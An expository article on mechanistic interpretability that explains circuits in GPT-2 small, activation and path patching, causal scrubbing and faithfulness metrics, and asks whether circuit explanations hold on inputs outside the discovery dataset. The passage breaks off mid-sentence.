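# Do interpretability findings hold on inputs they were not tested on?

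## What an interpretability hypothesis claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A trained network consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted a large body of examples. Nobody wrote down the steps that lead from input to output, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

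One much-studied case is a sentence about two people. Given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, ranks "Mary" above "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that the model gets there in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
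2. Drop any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They called the task indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the sentence. Researchers still use it as a standard test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

Someone could propose this three-step rule without examining the model's internals. Wang and colleagues made it a claim about GPT-2 small by also naming 26 components inside the network and assigning each group of them a role. An interpretability hypothesis, or explanation, is a claim that named internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour on a given set of inputs.

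### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 layers. Each layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that carries all information passed from earlier layers to later ones and does no processing itself.

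Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers read from the stream and write to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head reads from the stream at some tokens and writes to it at another. For each text, the head computes a new attention pattern, which sets how much it reads from each token. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each layer. MLP layers transform the information at one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

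The three steps of the name algorithm correspond to three main groups of heads. At the second "John", the *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred. The *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the third group, the *name mover heads*, attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to into the output, which is now "Mary". The rest of the 26 heads include two that make the right answer less likely.

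A neural network can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. A node can be as large as a whole layer or as small as a single neuron. A circuit is a small part of the graph that supposedly carries out some behaviour. A path is one route through the graph from the input to the output. In a model with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, one path runs directly from the token to the output, and one runs through each head. Elhage and colleagues showed that this model's computation can be expanded into a sum with one term for each path, so it makes sense to ask how much a single path contributes.

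### Patching and ablation

A head's strong attention to "Mary" is some evidence that the head affects the answer, but it may have no effect. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, calling something a circuit makes a causal claim, and the usual way to test a causal claim is to intervene.

The standard intervention is patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing one component's value with the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises relative to the logit for "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark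 the sentence mentions. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. The Colosseum sentence is the reference input, whose output the researcher wants to explain, and the Louvre sentence is the counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement values.

The choice of counterfactual input determines what the experiment can find. If the replacement values come from "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure locates the parts that track the language of the prompt. It can't find a component that behaves identically on both inputs, however much the model depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about the country each leads. The swap finds the parts that deal with the particular politician, but misses any part that establishes that the answer should be a country, because both sentences call for a country.

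Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output being near its usual level. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they replaced each output with its average over a set of sentences. A third option is patching, which inserts the component's value from another input. The argument for patching, reported in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), is that zeros and averages can push a network into internal states far from any that a real input would produce.

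To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Such an average preserves the fact that a name stands at a certain place, but not which name it is or that one of the names repeats. They left the MLP layers in place and measured performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. For the intact model, this difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences (a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John"), and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The circuit alone fell short of the full model by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance. This comparison measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit's behaviour matches the full network's.

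An 87% score still leaves a good deal unexplained. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little began to do the same job. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model by different amounts, and found some with a gap as large as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. And they did not explain the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer after the first had little effect, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

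All of these gaps appeared on the sentences that the circuit was meant to explain. Whether the circuit also describes what GPT-2 small does with other sentences is a separate question, because an explanation could be complete for one set of inputs and wrong for another.

### On and off the distribution

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A procedure like this defines an input distribution, which is the set of inputs that can occur and how often each one does. Running the procedure again can produce new sentences, but they come from the same distribution. An off-distribution input comes from another source, such as a new template or a page of a novel.

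Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why the difference matters in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned to use location. Testing it on more pictures that followed the pattern would not have exposed this, since location matched shape in all of them. Similarly, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on how common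 pneumonia was there.

In these examples, "off-distribution" means unlike the network's training data. For an explanation, the relevant comparison is with the discovery dataset, the inputs on which researchers found or first tested the hypothesis. The two datasets can be very different. GPT-2 small was trained on a huge collection of web pages, so an ordinary news story resembles its training data but is very unlike the 15 templates.

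The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) separates covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, from semantic shift, in which the relation between inputs and answers changes as well. Only covariate shift can arise for an explanation of a finished network, because the explanation has to match the network's own output, and the output for a given input stays the same unless someone retrains the model. If a circuit stops being faithful on new sentences, the cause must be how the unchanged network processes them.

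### Inductive bias and regularisation

At least three rules fit the training pictures of stars and moons: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Since all three fit, which one a network learns depends on something other than the pictures, called inductive bias. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, define it as whatever lets a learning algorithm favor one solution over another independently of the observed data.

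One example is the convolutional network, long a standard design for image recognition. It applies the same small filters at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Geirhos and colleagues used a network without this restriction, and it learned the location rule. They note that a convolutional design would have ruled out that shortcut.

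Regularisation is one way to give a method an inductive bias. It adds a penalty or constraint that steers the method towards certain solutions. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the example of fitting a curve to points with a polynomial,

$$f(x) = w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots + w_Jx^J.$$

If the points lie on a straight line and $J$ is large, many choices of the coefficients $w_j$ pass through every point, and most of them swing wildly in between. Now let the fitting procedure minimise

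$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The factor $\gamma^j$ grows with $j$, so the procedure penalizes higher powers of $x$ more heavily. It therefore chooses the straight line, but it can still fit a curve if a line fits the data poorly.

Several circuits may reproduce a network's behaviour equally well on the discovery dataset. A search method that favours the circuit with the fewest components has an inductive bias, which helps if that circuit is also the one that matches the network on other inputs.

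### The question of other inputs

Path patching is a form of patching that changes the information travelling along chosen paths and leaves the other paths alone. Wang and colleagues used a simple version of it to find their circuit, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a general test for hypotheses about which paths matter. The paper lists as a limitation that path patching "makes no claims outside the tested distribution". A path may contribute almost nothing on the tested inputs because of a property they happen to share, but matter a great deal on inputs without that property.

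Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared this to training a model, where low error on the training distribution does not guarantee low error elsewhere. They suggested that the traditional machine learning remedies of a suitable inductive bias, more diverse data and regularisation could make generalisation more likely. They also mentioned architectures that are easier to interpret and training that rewards interpretability. Heimersheim and Nanda noted the same limit for activation patching in general. Both papers are describing what the evidence supports. A circuit found on 15 templates may also work on a sixteenth, but the original experiment does not show that it will.

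The limit matters because one of the main reasons for explaining a model is to predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tried. For inputs already tested, people can simply run the model and look. Wang and colleagues list better prediction of off-distribution behaviour among the benefits of understanding mechanisms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that deep networks are not guaranteed to behave robustly off-distribution, and hope that a simplified description of a network will be easier to reason about than the network itself. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, estimates of its performance on unfamiliar data are critical to safety, above all where labelled test examples are scarce.

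*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, argues that an interpretation that has found a real mechanism should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that keep the mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. Researchers have seldom tested their explanations this way. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability work often predicts how a model will respond when someone intervenes on its internal parts, but rarely how it will respond to inputs it has not seen.

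## How path patching works and why the dataset is part of the claim

Path patching tests whether a chosen set of paths is enough to produce a network's behaviour. It shows which parts matter and leaves open what they compute. To make the test exact, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write a hypothesis as a tuple, a list with four entries:

$$H = (\mathcal{G}, \delta, P, D)$$

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the network drawn as a graph. The same network can be drawn coarsely (one node per layer) or finely (one node per head).
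- $\delta$ is a measure of how much two outputs differ. It can be the absolute difference between two numbers, or the KL divergence between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart.
- $P$ is the set of important paths. All other paths count as unimportant.
- $D$ is a distribution of input pairs $(x_r, x_c)$, where $x_r$ is the reference input and $x_c$ the counterfactual input.

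$D$ consists of pairs because the counterfactual input often depends on the reference input, as when a researcher changes one name in a sentence. The counterfactual can also be a random draw from the same dataset, an average or a string of zeros. Since $D$ is one of the four entries in a hypothesis, changing it makes a different hypothesis, even if the network and the paths stay the same.

### Giving every path its own input

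The paper's running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$. Each layer adds its output to its input, as in the residual stream:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x).$$

Four paths lead from the input to the output. One skips both layers, one goes through $f_0$ only, one through $f_1$ only, and one through $f_0$ and then $f_1$.

Suppose a researcher suspects that $f_1$ doesn't use what $f_0$ writes, which could happen if the two layers use different parts of the residual stream. If so, the path through both layers is unimportant. To test this, the researcher has to replace the output of $f_0$ only in the input to $f_1$, because $f_0$ also contributes directly to the final output and replacing its output everywhere would change that contribution too.

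Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this with an operation they call Treeify. Wherever several later nodes use the same part of the graph, Treeify gives each of them its own copy, until every path starts from a separate copy of the input. For the two-layer network the result is

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

With the same $x$ in all four places, this equals $G(x)$. To test the hypothesis, the researcher feeds the counterfactual input to the unimportant path, which starts at $x_3$, and the reference input to the other three:

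$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1(f_0(x_c) + x_r) + f_0(x_r) + x_r.$$

If $f_1$ really ignores $f_0$, the result equals $G(x_r)$.

When a hypothesis has several unimportant paths, they all receive the same counterfactual input. Suppose three components compute the same function $f$ and a later component averages their outputs. With a shared counterfactual $x_c$, the average is $f(x_c)$, a value the network could produce without patching. Three different counterfactuals would give a blend that the network might never produce without patching, which could affect later layers in unusual ways. Sharing also saves computation, since the number of paths grows exponentially with depth and the software can reuse repeated terms.

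### Measuring what the paths leave out

Strictly, a hypothesis holds only if $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ matches $G(x_r)$ on every pair in $D$. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found this too demanding for modern networks: a hypothesis that passes has to cover very few inputs or call nearly everything important. They therefore measure the average unexplained effect,

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))\big],$$

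where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs drawn from $D$. An average can be small despite large errors on a few inputs, so the paper suggests the maximum instead where rare failures matter. For scale, it defines the average total effect, which is the change in output when every path receives the counterfactual input:

$$\mathrm{ATE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta(G(x_r), G(x_c))\big].$$

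The proportion explained is then

$$\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}(H)}\right) \times 100\%.$$

It is 100% if all paths count as important, and it can fall below zero.

$D$ appears in both averages, so the share of the effect that a hypothesis explains depends on the inputs in $D$. In the two-layer network, let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(z) = z^2$, and let $\delta$ be the absolute difference. For the reference input 1, the network outputs $3^2 + 3 = 12$. With the counterfactual input 2 on the path through both layers, the output becomes $(4+1)^2 + 3 = 28$, a change of 16. Feeding 2 to the whole network gives 42, a change of 30, so the hypothesis explains the remaining 14, or 47% of the effect. With the counterfactual input 0, the two changes are 8 and 12, and the same hypothesis explains 33%.

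The denominator can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. If $\delta$ measures the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) and the model is usually right with high confidence, feeding it the wrong input makes the loss very large, so even a poor hypothesis scores close to 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest dividing by the loss of a uniform guess in such cases. They also warn that a low AUE shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components, a hypothesis that includes any majority of them has an AUE of zero, even though it leaves out the rest.

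### An explanation of induction, revised three times

The paper's main experiment studies induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence as it went before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns high probability to "athan". Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. At the first "athan", a *previous-token head* records that the token before was "N". At the second "N", an *induction head* in a later layer attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "athan".

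An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the position it writes to, with a *key* at each position it could read from. It attends most where the two match, and copies the *value* from there. Under the simple explanation, the induction head's query and value should each depend only on the token at its own position, and its key should depend only on the previous-token head.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They number heads by layer and position, counting from zero. Head 0.0 is the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are the induction heads. The reference inputs were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts that the model had not trained on, and the counterfactual inputs were random texts from the same set. $\delta$ was the absolute change in loss at each token. On their scale, 0% means that a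 hypothesis does no better than assuming the two induction heads have no effect.

The value part alone explained 64.1%, the key part 53.3% and the query part 48.7%. Together they explained only 28.2%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis three times:

1. Several heads in the first layer attend to the token at their own position and so pass on a transformed copy of it. Adding these paths raised the score to 48.6%.
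2. Some first-layer heads attend to several recent tokens, which would let the induction heads match longer sequences. Allowing queries and keys to depend on a window of three tokens raised it to 55.2%.
3. The remaining errors were often on names such as "Newport" that had already appeared in the text. Head 1.5 seems to have a second job, which the paper calls parroting: it makes uncommon words more likely once they have occurred, whether or not the preceding token matches. Adding the paths this requires raised the score to 73.5%.

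Before the last revision, the researchers also scored the hypothesis on two subsets of the data. The induction subset contains tokens where induction tends to help. The repeats subset contains tokens that have already occurred in the text and are not among the 200 most common. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Tokens scored | AUE | ATE | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
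| Full dataset | 0.244 | 0.432 | 43.5% |
| Induction subset | 0.219 | 0.907 | 75.9% |
| Repeats subset | 0.777 | 1.444 | 46.2% |

The 43.5% for the full dataset differs from the 55.2% the paper gives for the same hypothesis, and the paper does not explain the gap. The rows are still worth comparing, because the same paths account for three quarters of the effect on the induction subset and less than half on the repeats subset. Someone who tested only on the induction subset could easily have missed what else head 1.5 does. The paths explain a slightly larger proportion of the effect on repeats than on the full dataset, but the total effect is larger on repeats, so the unexplained effect is three times as large.

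### How the counterfactual input fixes the question

In a second experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept the reference inputs fixed and varied the source of the replacement values. They gave GPT-2 small the text "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N between 0 and 100. The model usually continues with a larger number, and it assigns 88.1% of its probability to numbers of some kind. For individual heads, the researchers then either patched in the head's value from the same text with a different N or added random noise to the head's input.

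| Heads changed | Numeric answer after noise | Numeric answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Patching heads 5.6 and 6.1 barely changed the output, while noise made a numeric answer less likely. The paper's tentative explanation is that these heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Swapping in a different number doesn't change that, so patching can't reveal heads that respond only to whether the token is a number. Patching all heads changed the output a lot, and by more than noise did in KL divergence, but the change was in which number the model predicted.

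So heads 5.6 and 6.1 matter little for using the value of N and more for making the model answer with a number. Some of the effects of noise may also come from unnatural internal states, which are a problem with zeros and averages too. The paper concedes that without a known right answer, nobody can say for certain which method is more accurate.

Later researchers have built this into their methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) assign fixed counterfactual inputs to every example in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, because they hold that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual for a sentence about John and Mary replaces one name with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice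 questions, uses two counterfactuals for this reason, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content.

Changing the counterfactual does not always change the account of the mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared several kinds of counterfactual in ESM-3, a model of protein sequences, and found that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism.

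### Scores that depend on the ablation method

The 87% faithfulness score of the name circuit in GPT-2 small also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the circuit with other reasonable methods. They ablated single connections instead of whole heads, used values from another sentence instead of averages, and ablated at every token instead of only where the circuit was supposed to be inactive. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher. The version that best matches the original hypothesis, with single connections at specific tokens, had a median score well above 100%.

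Even the order of the arithmetic affected the scores. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then computed a percentage. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues investigated why the methods disagree, using tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. One of these models computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems not to belong to the circuit. It seems essential if its value is set to zero instead, because that destroys the position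 information. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes on this model because they used values from other inputs, while the answer key was based on setting values to zero. When Miller and colleagues used a matching key, all three found the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation and the metric. For the name task, they recommend replacing activations with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and with averages if it should leave that out.

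Later work explains some of the extreme scores. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the worst scores on individual prompts came mostly from dividing by a number close to zero. When the full model's effect on a prompt is tiny, even a small gap between circuit and model becomes a huge percentage, and the gap itself tended to be smaller on those prompts. This addresses the concern about outliers but not the disagreement between ablation methods. According to *Circuit Condensation* (2026), scores can exceed 100% because patching everything outside a circuit can remove paths that were pushing the model towards wrong answers.

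Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model doing sums whose answers are all one too high. Ablating the relevant heads restored ordinary addition whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values specific to each example. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the same conclusions with zeros as with averages across six tasks and five models.

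In other cases the result depends on how the researchers search. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for the backup heads that take over in GPT-2 small when the usual heads for the name task are removed. It scored each method's ranking of the heads on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored from 0.603 to 0.753, depending on which of four values replaced the removed head's output. A ranking based on removing heads jointly scored from 0.941 to 0.974 across the same four values.

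### What causal scrubbing adds

A path-patching hypothesis specifies which paths matter but not what the components on them compute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues derived path patching from causal scrubbing, a more general method that tests both. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis pairs components of the network with steps of a simpler, human-readable computation.

Suppose the inputs are lists of three numbers and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. Both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) pass this check, so if the hypothesis is right, A's output on the second list can replace its output on the first without harming the network's performance. The algorithm starts at the network's output and works back towards the input, making random replacements of this kind wherever the hypothesis allows them. Components that the hypothesis treats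 as irrelevant receive values from any input in the dataset. Finally, the researcher compares the average loss of the scrubbed network with that of the original.

This is a harder test than most ablations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation and reports that even one of the conditions of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy. But the result still depends on the dataset. If no list in the data starts with a 4, the test can't distinguish "greater than 3" from "greater than 4".

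Redwood Research also applied causal scrubbing to induction, apparently in the same small transformer, since the architecture and head numbers match. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the simple explanation recovered 35% of the loss, compared with 28.2% under path patching. The scrubbing version was stricter about the key, since it allowed the previous-token head to pass on only the previous token. But the researchers scored it only on texts ending in a token after which induction tends to help, and they averaged the loss before comparing. Revised hypotheses recovered 62%, 76% and 91%, and a more specific variant recovered 86%. The two studies used different data and metrics, so these figures don't establish which one explained more of the model.

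### Errors that cancel out

Averaging before comparing has a fault of its own. If $L$ is the loss and $y_r$ the correct answer for $x_r$, a researcher can measure the error of a hypothesis in two ways:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|L(G_H(x_r,x_c),y_r) - L(G(x_r),y_r)\big| \quad\text{or}\quad \big|\mathbb{E}[L(G_H(x_r,x_c),y_r)] - \mathbb{E}[L(G(x_r),y_r)]\big|.$$

The left-hand version is the AUE with loss as the output. The right-hand version takes the absolute value after averaging, so examples where the patched network does better can offset examples where it does worse.

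Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built cases in which this makes a false hypothesis look perfect. In one of them, the inputs are the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the right answer is 1 if the two bits differ. The model outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the first bit at random, which corrects some answers and spoils as many others. The average error stays at 0.5, and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Measured by the AUE, the proportion explained is 0%, because the replacement changes the output on half of all pairs, just as often as replacing the whole input does.

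The same cancellation can happen when a model does better than chance. In another example, a model adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is 1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant. Replacing that number at random lowers the error to 0 a quarter of the time, raises it to 4 a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves it at 2, so the average error is still 2. Scheurer and colleagues warn that cancellation is more likely when a model is bad at its task, because a model with many errors has room to improve by accident. They advise looking at the loss on individual examples.

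There are still reasons to average first. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* argues that to match every output, an explanation would also have to account for the network's noise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a case where cancellation is useful. To find where a model stores facts about animals, a researcher can ask both which of two animals is bigger and which is smaller. A general preference for common words helps on one question and hurts on the other, so its effects cancel in the average. However, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also point out that Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score is a difference of averages too, and that the same cancellation can hide errors in it.

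Cancellation is a different problem from a narrow dataset. The four pairs of bits are all the inputs the first model can receive, so more data would not have exposed the false hypothesis. Comparing the hypothesis with the network on each example does expose it. That comparison doesn't help when the dataset is narrow, because a hypothesis can match the network on every tested example and still fail on inputs outside the dataset.

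## Why a path can look unimportant on one dataset and matter on another

Path patching counts a path as unimportant if feeding it a different input leaves the output nearly unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this result often depends on the dataset. The path's trigger may never occur in the dataset, another path may cancel its effect on every input, other paths may duplicate its effect, or the path may respond to a property that all the prompts share.

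### A path whose trigger never occurs

Suppose a network computes

$$y = u + 4r + (s - t),$$

where each letter stands for the signal arriving along one path. In the discovery dataset, $r$ is always 0 and $s$ always equals $t$. A researcher proposes that only the path carrying $u$ matters.

To test this, the researcher takes $u$ from the reference input and the other three signals from the counterfactual input. Both inputs come from the discovery dataset, so the counterfactual also has $r = 0$ and $s = t$. The patched and normal outputs are both $u$, so the AUE is exactly 0, even though the network multiplies $r$ by 4.

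Now take a wider distribution in which $r = 1$ on 10% of inputs and $s$ still equals $t$, and draw the two inputs independently. The patched output is wrong whenever exactly one of them has $r = 1$, which happens with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The error is then 4, so

$$\mathrm{AUE} = 0.18 \times 4 = 0.72.$$

The network and the choice of important paths are the same as before. Only the inputs have changed.

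A test can also miss a trigger that is in the dataset but rare. If $r = 1$ on one input in a thousand, the AUE is about 0.008, and a test on 100 random pairs has roughly an 82% chance of finding no error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues list this as a separate limitation because it applies even when the dataset covers everything the researcher cares about.

### Paths that cancel out

The paths carrying $s$ and $t$ are active in the discovery dataset. Suppose $s$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $t$ always equals $s$. Patching only $s$ changes the output by 1 on half of all pairs, so the AUE is 0.5. Patching only $t$ also gives an AUE of 0.5. But patching both from the same counterfactual input produces equal and opposite changes that cancel, so the AUE is 0.

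Path patching gives all unimportant paths the same counterfactual input, so it does not detect this pair. Taking $s$ and $t$ from separate inputs would reveal it, because the two values would then differ half the time and the AUE would again be 0.5.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider it an advantage that the shared input hides such pairs. A layer might learn to erase information that is useless or harmful for predictions on the data, for example by writing the negative of a signal already in the residual stream. The two signals then cancel, so an explanation can leave out both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would not expect this simplification to hold on arbitrary inputs. In the toy network, if $s$ and $t$ vary independently and $r$ stays at 0, the AUE rises to 0.75 even with a shared counterfactual.

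A researcher worried about other inputs could therefore run the test both ways. However, separate draws may produce unnatural internal states, and they can't reveal the path carrying $r$, because every draw from the discovery dataset has $r = 0$.

### Paths that do the same job

A majority of identical voters is enough for an AUE of zero. If the voters are identical on all inputs, leaving out the rest doesn't make predictions worse. But if they follow different rules that happen to agree on the discovery dataset, leaving some out can cause errors on other inputs.

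Suppose the majority of three voters, $a$, $b$ and $c$, decides a network's output, and a hypothesis says that only $a$ and $b$ matter. When all three agree, $c$ makes no difference. When $a$ and $b$ disagree, $c$ decides the outcome, but path patching gives $c$ a different input from the one $a$ and $b$ receive. If the three vote independently and at random on the new inputs, the patched network gives a different answer on a quarter of all input pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think real networks are more likely to contain correlated rules of thumb like these than exact copies. The rules' weighted votes might feed into a function that levels off at both ends, so that most of the votes are enough to settle the result.

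The backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers remove the name mover heads, look interchangeable on the 15 templates used to study them but may have different jobs on other text. Wang and colleagues examined how eight of them behave before the removal. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They also remark that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that redundancy is more likely to appear when researchers study only a slice of the training data.

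A faithfulness score doesn't show what a circuit has left out. Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's score. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while their 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they removed further heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the full model's performance dropped much less. The number of possible sets of heads to remove grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so they could only try a sample.

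Some search methods are especially likely to miss redundant paths. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses this with logic gates. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough to switch the output on. When both are on, corrupting one changes nothing, so a method that estimates each connection's effect separately finds neither. A method that removes connections one at a time finds only one of the two inputs, because removing the first makes the second essential. Restoring normal values in a corrupted run can recover both inputs of an OR gate, but it misses some or all of an AND gate, where restoring one input alone has no effect.

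Redundancy can also make the search result sensitive to small changes in the data. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a sequence of tokens and found different connections depending on how common the tokens were. They argue that when several routes are available, the model can do without any single connection, so slight differences between inputs can change which ones the search keeps.

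Some circuits have no backup that is easy to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. The researchers removed the circuit they had found in each model and searched the rest of the network for a replacement. The best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.0004, compared with at least 0.85 for the original circuits. The paper notes that there could still be a backup that only a different dataset would reveal, or one that involves many more connections.

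### A property that every prompt shares

A path can be active on every prompt and essential to the output, yet seem unimportant in a patching experiment. Suppose a network computes $y = k \times u$, and $k = 1$ on every prompt in the dataset. Patching $k$ from one prompt to another replaces 1 with 1, so the output doesn't change. But setting $k$ to 0 would make the output 0, and so would a new kind of prompt on which $k$ is 0. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in GPT-2 small, which seem to detect that a token is a number, are probably a real example.

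Replacing a component's output with its average over a dataset has the same problem, because the average keeps whatever is constant across the dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names so that the ablated heads would not keep the information that a name repeats. But in those sentences one person still gives something to another, so any component that recognises giving can be left out of the circuit without lowering the circuit's score.

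To find a component that responds to a property all the prompts share, the researcher needs a counterfactual input without that property, or an ablation, such as zeroing, that destroys the information about it. Either way, the researcher first has to notice what the prompts have in common.

### What happens when both names repeat

The sentences of the name task also repeat only one of the two names. Wang and colleagues broke this pattern by inserting a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A similar passage that repeated John's name instead gave a logit difference of 3.64, so the extra length did not cause the drop. Wang and colleagues also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which could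 not happen in their original data.

They tested only the full model on these passages. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit as well. They used two new kinds of prompt:

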